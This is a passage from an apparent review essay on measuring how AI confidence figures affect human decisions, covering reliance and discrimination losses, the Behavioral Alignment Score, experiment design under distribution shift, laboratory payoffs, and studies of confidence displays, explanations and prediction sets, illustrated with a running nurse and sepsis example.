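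The report's value also depends on which cases the nurse finds hard. A nurse who is right in 80% of the high-confidence cases and 50% of the low-confidence ones still averages 65%, but the rule then gives 45 + 25 = 70 correct decisions. Always following the AI gives the same number, so the report adds nothing. If the nurse is instead right in 50% of the high-confidence cases and 80% of the low-confidence ones, the rule gives 45 + 40 = 85 correct decisions, and the report adds 15. The AI's calibration and AUROC are the same in all these examples, so testers also have to record what people decide without help.

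### Trust, satisfaction and agreement

A trust rating can't measure any of this. A nurse might rate the system 8 out of 10 both before and after the change, even though using it the same way led to 77.5 right decisions before and 62.5 after. Ratings can also differ from behaviour, which is one reason Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, asked participants to bet up to 10 cents on each judgement instead of just rating their confidence. Satisfaction has the same weakness, since people may enjoy using a system that sounds certain about everything.

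How often people agree with the AI doesn't show whether they followed it in the right cases, even though it looks like a more objective measure. If one nurse follows the AI only in the 50 high-confidence cases and another only in the 50 low-confidence cases, both follow it half the time, but the first gets 77.5 decisions right on average and the second gets 57.5.

Such measures can still help explain a result. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimate the AI's accuracy on every trial and choose whether to do the task themselves or hand it over. They also fill in separate trust questionnaires before and after the experiment. If people estimate the accuracy correctly but still hand over the wrong tasks, a more accurate confidence figure alone is unlikely to help them.

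### Comparing people with an ideal user

The 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues measures people against an ideal user with three scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, here 70.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal user who picks, case by case, whichever recommendation has the better expected payoff, here 77.5.
- The observed score, B, is what real people achieve, here 72.

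The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources. In this example Δ is 7.5, and the real nurse gained 2, or 27% of it.

The framework then divides the missing 5.5 decisions into two kinds of loss. It defines a person's reliance level as how often the person takes the AI's answer when the two disagree. If each case has two possible answers, and the nurse's errors are unrelated to the AI's within each group, the nurse and the AI will disagree in 19 high-confidence cases and 25 low-confidence ones. An ideal user takes the AI's answer in all of the high-confidence disagreements and none of the low-confidence ones. That is 19 of the 44 disagreements, a reliance level of 43%.

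Suppose the real nurse took the AI's answer in 29 of the 44 disagreements. The best possible way to follow it that often is to do so in the 19 high-confidence cases and 10 of the others. In low-confidence disagreements the AI is right 35% of the time and the nurse 65%, so those 10 cases cost 3 decisions and leave a score of 74.5. Guo and colleagues call this score Rᵐ. The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ = (77.5 − 74.5)/7.5 = 40%

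discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ = (74.5 − 72)/7.5 = 33%

The nurse lost 3 decisions by following the AI too often and 2.5 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling the nurse the AI's overall accuracy might reduce the first loss, but reducing the second requires helping the nurse tell cases apart. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one will probably affect the other.

The framework was applied to three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that explanations of the AI's answers did not help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. In the new analysis, people did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would, but this only slightly lowered their performance. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

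In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from also considering their opinions, so the experiment had little chance of showing a team that outperformed the AI. Researchers can avoid this by estimating Δ from pilot data before recruiting participants.

The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different. No two hotel reviews are identical, so researchers have to decide which ones are similar enough to group together. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper estimate by treating each case as unique, which in effect lets the ideal user know the outcome, and a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. Their main charts use the upper estimate, so some of the discrimination loss in them reflects errors that nobody could have avoided. They report that their conclusions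 also held with the lower estimate.

### Information that people leave unused

The 2024 framework limits the ideal user to choosing between two answers, which doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a price, where a person might settle on a figure in between. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, removed that limit. They ask how much an ideal user could gain from a piece of information V beyond what people's decisions D already reflect:

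extra value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

R is again the best achievable expected payoff, now using the information in brackets. If V is a confidence report and the extra value is large, people are not using information that the report contains. If the extra value is close to zero, either they already use that information or it is irrelevant to the decision.

They applied this kind of analysis to the judgements of 5,524 people who had tried to tell real videos from deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

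Potential value can also differ greatly from realised value. In a further experiment, 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a prediction from one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. For an ideal user, this model was worth a 4.6-point reduction in percentage error beyond people's own estimates, compared with 2.0 points for the other model. Real participants improved by 6.2 points with the first and 6.0 with the second. The better model came out ahead, as predicted, but by much less than its potential value implied. (Both improvements exceed the ideal figures because the ideal user had already corrected people's systematic errors.)

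*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that receiving information can never leave an ideal user worse off, because the user can always ignore it. Real users can end up worse off, as did the nurse who kept the old rule after conditions changed. She got 62.5 decisions right and would have got 65 without the AI.

### What participants need to be told

Researchers can't fairly call a decision bad unless the participant had enough information to work out a better one. According to Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, participants must therefore know their options, the possible outcomes and how each combination of option and outcome will be scored. They also need enough information to estimate the probability of each outcome, either from the display or from background figures and examples.

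Hullman and colleagues checked 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 used the same scoring rule to pay participants and analyse their answers.

A mismatch between the two rules can turn good decisions into apparent mistakes. In one of their examples, a participant decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. If p is the probability of a delay, booking is the better choice when

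0.5(1 − p) − p > −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p, which simplifies to p < 36%

A participant who turns down a flight with a 40% chance of delay has therefore made the best choice. A researcher who counted only whether the decision matched the outcome would mark that choice wrong 60% of the time.

### Scoring a model by the decisions it supports

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers have also tried simulating users. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score, which simulates users who either accept a model's answer or do without one. It uses the payoffs Kalai and colleagues proposed for test questions: a user with threshold t earns 1 for accepting a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for doing without. The simulated user treats the stated confidence s as the probability that the answer is right,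 and accepts whenever s is at least t.

BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer then scores s, and a wrong one scores

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

If an answer has probability p of being right and is given with confidence s, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily. A wrong answer scores −1.4 at 90% confidence, −3.6 at 99% and −5.9 at 99.9%. The Brier scores for the last two are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998.

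This severity exposes differences that other measures miss. On a test of obscure facts, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same expected calibration error (68% and 69%) and ranked their answers about equally well. Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97 versus −1.26) because more of its wrong answers came with near-certain confidence. The severity also makes the score unstable on small tests. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to score agents, warns that a single failed attempt with near-certain confidence can dominate the result.

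BAS may add little to an existing measure, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Wu and colleagues found the two highly correlated across models and tests. BAS is easier to interpret, however, because a score of 0 means that users do as well without the model. After the team recalibrated GPT-4o-mini on the obscure facts, its BAS rose from −3.86 to 0.001, so its confidence no longer misled users, but they gained almost nothing by consulting it.

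If the nurse's AI states 90% confidence in one group and 50% in the other, its BAS is 0.41 in ordinary conditions, compared with 0.34 if it stated 70% every time. After the change, the score falls to 0.07, which is still positive even though the nurse would now do better to ignore the AI. The score stays positive because a simulated user who declines an answer gets nothing, whereas a nurse who declines it can still make a judgement that is right 65% of the time.

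Averaging over all thresholds can also hide a serious loss. With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. Accepting the 50 high-confidence answers earned 45 − 20 = 25 points before the change and 30 − 80 = −50 after it. Wu and colleagues allow testers to give some thresholds more weight, which a hospital could do if it knew how serious its errors were. BAS is useful for screening models before a trial, but it doesn't involve people, so it can't show how they would respond to the confidence figures.

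### Testing people through a change

The National Academies committee called for methods of testing teams of people and AI at or beyond the limits of the AI's competence. It said that measuring a team before, during and after a disturbance was a promising method. Such tests have been uncommon. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) found that only a few studies of people working with AI had examined distribution shift.

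A test first needs groups that differ only in what they see. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. A control group had no AI. The other groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. Comparing the group that saw confidence with the group that saw only predictions isolates the effect of showing confidence.

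Behzad and colleagues also counted how often participants followed the AI when it was right, when it was wrong and overconfident, and when it was wrong but reported suitably low confidence. The AI was wrong in 8 of the 40 paid trials, and the researchers chose these so that its confidence was misleading in half of them. This selection lets them see how people respond to misleading confidence figures, but it also makes the total score depend on the researchers' mix of cases.

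For the change itself, Dhuliawala and colleagues offer a model. Each participant judged 60 answers from a simulated AI. In one group, the first 10 answers had informative confidence figures, the next 5 were wrong but came with high confidence, and the last 45 were like the first 10. Nobody warned the participants. A comparison group saw 60 ordinary answers. The researchers then estimated the effect on each person's bets with a model whose main terms are

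bet at trial t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ × (1 if t > 15, otherwise 0)

β₁ captures gradual change with practice, and β₂ captures the jump after the bad answers. The questions had invented premises, because participants in earlier trials had looked up the answers to real ones.

This design tests how people recover from a brief failure. An experiment that imitated a pandemic would have to keep the new conditions in place until the end. The ordinary answers were not calibrated in the usual sense, since every answer with a confidence above 55% was right. An ideal user could have judged about 91% of the ordinary answers correctly. The comparison group judged 89% correctly, so it had almost no room to improve, which would be hard to see without the ideal user as a benchmark.

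When the AI's accuracy changes without notice, participants should be compared with an ideal learner who sees the same cases and feedback. Otherwise, the test seems to break the rule that participants must have enough information to find the best decision. Suppose the learner starts with a 5% probability that the AI's high-confidence answers are now right 60% of the time instead of 90%. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of a change by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each right one multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The learner should stop following the AI once the probability of a change passes 83%, because the expected accuracy of its high-confidence answers then drops below the nurse's 65%. On average this takes about 15 high-confidence cases, or 30 cases in all. An experiment that stopped 10 cases after the change would be too short to judge participants fairly, because even an ideal learner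 would not yet have enough evidence of the change.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) shows how to measure such learning. At each confidence level, it compares how often the AI was right with how often participants believed it was right, in the first 10 of 50 trials and again in the last 10. To test the effect of a change, researchers could compare these two rates just before the change, just after it and at the end. Feedback should arrive about as quickly as it would in practice, where a nurse, for example, may wait days for a diagnosis.

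To count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, *Raising the Stakes* (2025) records people's initial decisions and then calculates two rates. One is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and the other is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Even an ideal user won't reach 100% on both, so each rate needs its own benchmark:

| | Switches when the AI is right and the nurse wrong | Keeps own answer when the nurse is right and the AI wrong |
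|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI only at high confidence, ordinary conditions | 64% | 83% |
| Same rule, after the change | 55% | 56% |
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% |

The sharp fall in the second column shows that the old rule now mainly causes over-reliance. A nurse who stopped using the AI in ordinary conditions would show the opposite pattern.

Detecting a small gain also requires many decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 72% correct, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 8,000 decisions per group. If each person makes 40 decisions, that means 200 people per group, or more if people differ much in skill. The studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants, which is usually too few to detect such a gain when a study divides them into several groups.

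They also found that about a third of the studies simulated the AI. They recommend testing people who know the field as well as crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks. Crowd workers can provide the thousands of decisions needed to compare displays, while experts can show whether the result holds for people who have their own knowledge and notice different warning signs. A hospital could show nurses old records from ordinary winters, then switch without warning to records from spring 2020, and score their decisions against the eventual diagnoses.

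Even a simulation with expert participants leaves out some of what happens at work. The National Academies report describes an AI system that matched specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that emerged only in the field. A final test therefore has to take place where people will use the system. Researchers should randomly assign the confidence display to nurses or whole wards, not to individual patients, because a nurse who sees the confidence figures for some patients may start to judge the others differently.

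### Do laboratory payoffs misrepresent real stakes?

Critics can reasonably doubt that we can learn much about nurses, who may lose a patient by misjudging a case, from study participants who may lose a few cents. Low pay can even make over-reliance sensible. Suppose a right answer earns 5 cents, and half a minute of thought raises the chance of being right from 50% to 65%. Thinking then adds 0.75 cents on average. Someone who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere would make 10 cents in that half minute, so accepting the AI's answer is the better choice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) likewise treats rewards as part of the explanation for over-reliance.

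There is little evidence on how much stakes matter. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 experiments with crowd workers, of which 52 mentioned a bonus but only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results. One experiment found that rewards changed over-reliance. Another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust in a model, at least within the small range it tested. These two experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results don't really contradict each other. *Raising the Stakes* varied both the bonus and the scenario, describing the same disease as either mild or life-threatening, but participants still know that no patient exists.

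Hullman and colleagues accept that applying laboratory results to the world "will always be a leap of faith". They argue for telling participants the payoffs because otherwise nobody can say what a good decision would have been. Leaving the payoffs vague doesn't reproduce real-world ones, because participants then guess at different goals and researchers can't tell a mistake from a different aim.

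Researchers can partly meet the objection by asking participants for probabilities as well as choices, and paying them by a proper scoring rule. They can then apply other payoffs to the same answers. If a participant estimates a 15% chance that a patient has sepsis, that estimate implies calling the doctor in a hospital that calls at 10%, but not in one that calls at 20%. This corrects for differences in values but not in effort. A tired nurse with eight patients may pay less attention than a participant with one screen, and a nurse who fears a lawsuit may pay more.

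The objection is therefore strongest when researchers use a laboratory result to predict how often nurses will follow an alert, or how many wrong decisions a report will prevent on a ward. It is weaker when they compare two displays under the same payoffs, though the ranking could still change if one display takes more effort to read. Researchers can check for that by repeating the comparison at several levels of pay. If a display helps only when the bonus is large, it probably needs more attention than people will give it when they have little to gain.

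## Do people decide better when shown an AI's confidence?

Seeing an AI's confidence affected when people followed its recommendations but did not make their decisions more accurate, according to *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). In the experiment, 72 online workers read census records and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each record listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and the share of people with each attribute who earned that much.

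After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 cases, earning 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. Participants first answered alone, then saw information about the AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

Participants who were not shown the AI's confidence switched to its answer about equally often whatever that confidence was. Those who were shown it switched much more often when it was above 80%, even if they could use the AI's answer only by handing over the decision without seeing that answer. In that sense, showing the AI's confidence improved the calibration of trust, but it did not make a significant difference to final accuracy.

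Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than participants at every level of its confidence, so when it was unsure, a participant's own answer was usually no better. When it was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already. An ideal user who knew only these averages would have followed the AI every time, whether or not they saw the message.

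The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. With 1,440 decisions from each half of the sample, it would usually miss a gain of less than about 4.5 percentage points. Later experiments have found gains, but their size depends on what people know, what feedback they get, how the interface shows uncertainty and how serious a mistake would be.

### What the person can add

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by showing them each person's marital status, the most important attribute, while withholding it from the AI. This made no significant difference. The extra information gave them little advantage because the AI was right on 83% of ordinary test cases without it, compared with 84% with it.

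A larger experiment did find a benefit. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (2023), Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw a ranked list of labels from an image-recognition model, and about half also saw the probability of each label, as a number and a coloured bar.

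| | People alone | With ranked labels | With labels and probabilities | AI's first label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

Showing people the AI's probabilities raised their accuracy by 5 points overall, far more than chance would explain. Yet they would have done slightly better by always choosing the first label. Some of the gain may have come from following the more accurate AI more often. Participants roughly matched the AI on animals, which they said they knew better than plants.

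Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much the AI's discrimination matters. They first worked out what an ideal user could achieve by following the AI whenever its stated confidence implied a higher chance of being right than the user's own. If the user's accuracy is h and the AI's is θ, the combined accuracy is

h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

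Here d is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the user rejects because the confidence is too low, and Φ(r + d) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first part of the sum counts the cases where the user keeps their own answer and is right, and the second counts the right answers the user takes from the AI. The AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), so a larger d means better discrimination.

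They then asked 110 people to watch coloured dots scroll past and say which of four colours was most common. Each person worked through 100 animations with one of five simulated AIs. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, could change their answer, and then learned the correct colour. The last column below applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
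|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People whose AI gave confidence figures that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones finished 11 points ahead of people whose equally accurate AI gave uninformative figures. An AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.89. Participants came close to the formula's ideal, and the group that finished 11 points ahead slightly exceeded it. This is possible because the formula treats a person as equally sure about every answer, while real people can keep their own answer when they feel certain.

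The largest gains require better discrimination than most real systems have. Almost all the AUROCs in the language model tests described earlier were below 0.99. At 0.76, a more typical level, people did only 2 points better than with uninformative confidence figures, and with about 22 people per group, that difference could be due to chance.

The dot task also favoured the combination of person and AI. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so the simulated AI was presumably no less confident on animations that people found hard. People judged as well when the AI was unsure as when it was confident. In the census task, people also had difficulty with the cases the AI was unsure about. The AI's AUROC there was about 0.72, assuming its calibrated confidence was spread evenly from 50% to 100%. Even without the overlap in errors, the expected gain would have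 been only a few points.

### Learning what the figures mean

With feedback, people can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibration. In the 50-trial experiment in *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common dot colour. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The researchers compared four versions of the AI, each right half the time. The table gives participants' accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

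| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong, low when right) | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. In the first ten trials, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its right ones.

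The researchers explain this with a model in which each person has two beliefs about the AI, baseline trust and sensitivity. Baseline trust raises or lowers the person's estimate of the AI's accuracy at every level of confidence. Sensitivity sets how much that estimate changes when the AI's confidence changes. After each trial, the person compares the estimate with what happened and adjusts both beliefs. The adjustments are larger when the result is surprising, and the adjustment to sensitivity is also larger when the stated confidence is far from 50%.

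Suppose a participant with typical starting beliefs sees the AI state 90% confidence and judges it 87% likely to be right. If the AI is wrong, the average learning rates for the group with the overconfident AI imply that the participant will treat the next 90% as about 79%. Most of that drop comes from lower baseline trust. When the overconfident AI was right, participants mainly became more sensitive to its stated confidence. By the end, they had learned that its figures were too high, but that it was more likely to be right when it stated a higher one.

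Participants still did not correct enough. Their average estimates at the end imply that they treated a stated confidence of about two thirds as a 50% chance of being right, whereas the best cut-off was about 75%.

Participants found reversed confidence much harder to learn to use. In that group, 44% failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The participants who failed had a final sensitivity close to zero, so they had in effect stopped using the AI's confidence, rather than continuing to take high confidence as a sign of a right answer. Those who succeeded learned to take high confidence as a sign that the answer was likely wrong.

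These results are encouraging about overconfidence, but the conditions were unusually easy. An ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Participants learned the outcome immediately and had no useful judgement of their own to weigh against the AI's. A nurse has to learn from a weaker signal and often waits days to learn the outcome. Neither experience nor recalibration can fix poor discrimination.

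### When two kinds of confidence have to be combined

A nurse who also has an opinion about the patient has more to learn. If the nurse's suspicion has five levels and the AI's confidence has 11, there are 55 combinations, and in principle the nurse has to learn the best action for each.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show when this becomes simpler. They call the AI's confidence perfectly aligned with the person's if the outcome never becomes less likely when one of them is more confident and the other is at least as confident as before. For a patient with sepsis (Y = 1), nurse's suspicion h and AI probability b, this means

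P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The nurse then needs to learn only five cut-offs, one for each level of suspicion, instead of 55 separate rules. For example, a worried nurse might call the doctor when the AI's figure passes 20%, and an unworried one when it passes 60%.

The paper measures losses during learning as *regret*, the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, any learner's worst-case regret without alignment is at least proportional to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple learning procedure keeps regret within an amount proportional to √(H × T × log T). This limit does not depend on B, so a finer AI confidence scale does not slow learning.

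Calibration does not guarantee alignment. Suppose the software shows 60%. Half the nurses are worried, and 90% of their patients have sepsis. The other half are unworried because they know of a harmless cause for the fever, and 30% of their patients have sepsis. When the software shows 40%, the sepsis rates are 45% for worried nurses and 35% for unworried ones. Both figures are calibrated across all patients, yet an unworried nurse should be slightly more concerned at 40% than at 60%. Many participants in the dot experiment failed to learn this kind of reversed signal.

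Alignment is compatible with the idea that people and AI should have different knowledge. A nurse and an AI can rely on different evidence and make different mistakes, as long as sepsis is more likely when either one's confidence in that diagnosis is higher.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning algorithms on data from two earlier experiments with people, so this work does not yet show that alignment helps people learn. An algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could learn more efficiently than one that did not, even when alignment was imperfect. The theory also assumes that the learner always finds out the correct answer, which would not hold in a hospital that tests only the patients who trigger alerts.

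### Percentages, labels and wording

People also have to understand what a confidence figure means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who interpreted a percentage in conflicting ways. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, which would make further checking seem unnecessary. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

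The team then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator, while others showed a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence message, source icons, or source icons with cautious or confident wording.

High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer only slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Trust was slightly higher with a high-or-low label than with a percentage, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, that mattered far more than anything else, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust or overall impression.

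The effect unsurprisingly vanished once participants knew whether the answer was right, because they then had less need of the confidence indicator. Chatbot users usually have to act before they know this, so the initial effect is more relevant to them, and it was small. Participants also rated only a single answer and had no decision to make. The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so participants could not have used the indicator to tell them apart. The results show how strongly people first react to an indicator, but not whether a reliable one would help them over time.

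When a chatbot shows no figure, people infer its confidence from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence had a much lower expected calibration error than the readers', a difference the paper calls the *calibration gap*. On multiple-choice questions, readers' errors were mostly overestimates of the models' accuracy. The model has information about its reliability that its usual explanations do not convey. According to Li and Steyvers, the same line of research found that people were better at judging which answers were right when the explanations communicated the model's confidence effectively.

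The best format may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people either visual puzzles or logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. Each group had 20 people, and each person answered ten questions.

| What people saw | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
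|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer and the probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer and an explanation by a language model | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer only | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |

On the puzzles, none of the displays changed accuracy significantly compared with showing the AI's answer alone. On the logic questions, probabilities again did not help, but explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. People who read the explanations accepted 89% of the AI's right answers and found the correct answer 48% of the time when the AI was wrong. In a logic question, readers can check a written argument for flaws, but a probability doesn't help them find one. With only 200 decisions per group, though, the experiment would usually have failed to detect a benefit from probabilities smaller than about 14 points.

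People failed to use some of the information in the AI's probabilities on the puzzles. The researchers applied a simple rule to the same participants' answers. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the probabilities of its top two options were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the researchers devised the comparison after the experiment, so the gain may be smaller on new puzzles.

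### Lists and ranges

An AI can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers, as in the conformal prediction sets described earlier, which are longer when the model's confidence is low. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists in a randomised trial with 450 people. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, to identify the emotion in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

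For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers made both kinds of list contain the correct answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was. Participants could choose an answer outside the list, and they learned the correct answer after each trial.

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of participants' scores. They were also more accurate with conformal sets than with no help on every task, but the sets did not consistently make them faster.

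Much of the benefit of conformal sets came from cases where the model was confident enough to give a single answer. On the emotion task, people shown conformal sets averaging 2.5 answers were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown lists of three. With larger conformal sets from the same model, averaging 2.8 answers, accuracy was 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of the same size in both versions, but the version with larger sets included fewer single-answer sets.

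Even so, the model's first choice was right on 67.2% of the emotion questions, a higher share than people got right with any display. The model alone also did better on the task with names, while people with lists did better on photographs. The answers in each set were unranked, so participants could not see which one the model favoured. No group saw the model's best answer with a confidence percentage, so the trial can't show whether prediction sets are better than ordinary confidence figures.

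A set can also leave out the probability a decision-maker needs. Suppose a nurse sees the list "sepsis, pneumonia, flu" and knows that such lists contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The chance of sepsis could still be 80% or 5%, so a nurse who calls the doctor when it reaches 20% can't tell whether to call. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says more generally that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. It also notes that a set may show more clearly than a single answer with a percentage that several answers fit the evidence.

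Numerical ranges can confuse professionals too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had nurses and shift planners use a prototype that forecast care demand and staff absences up to 30 days ahead, with 95% prediction intervals. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals, and seeing the uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence could be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but that is hard to call an improvement when people have misunderstood the range.

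### Advice without a usable warning

People who get an answer with no indication of doubt may stop admitting that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

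In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The last three experiments also tested payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
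|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no payment (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI, people gave more answers but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that would have been correct. In the experiment with reminders and AI on request, where mistakes cost money, participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

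Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was unreliable, but participants did not know that. Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and the paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If they meant this as a probability, answering was a reasonable choice, and their mistake was believing the AI. Some newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general. Marcoccia and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether people would decline as rarely if the AI were usually right.

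A low confidence figure might have corrected the mistaken belief, but no group saw one. To help, the figure would also have had to be low on the questions the AI got wrong, and language models are often badly overconfident about obscure facts. Showing 90% confidence beside an invented turtle colour could have made matters worse.

Payment made people more careful. In the experiment with reminders, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment. When AI was available, payment also raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments. It did little to restore the willingness to decline, perhaps because 10 cents is a small loss or because participants still found the answers convincing. None of these experiments varied both the stakes and the confidence display, so they can't show whether people would give more weight to a confidence figure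 when the stakes are higher.

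## Do warnings and projections help people when conditions change?

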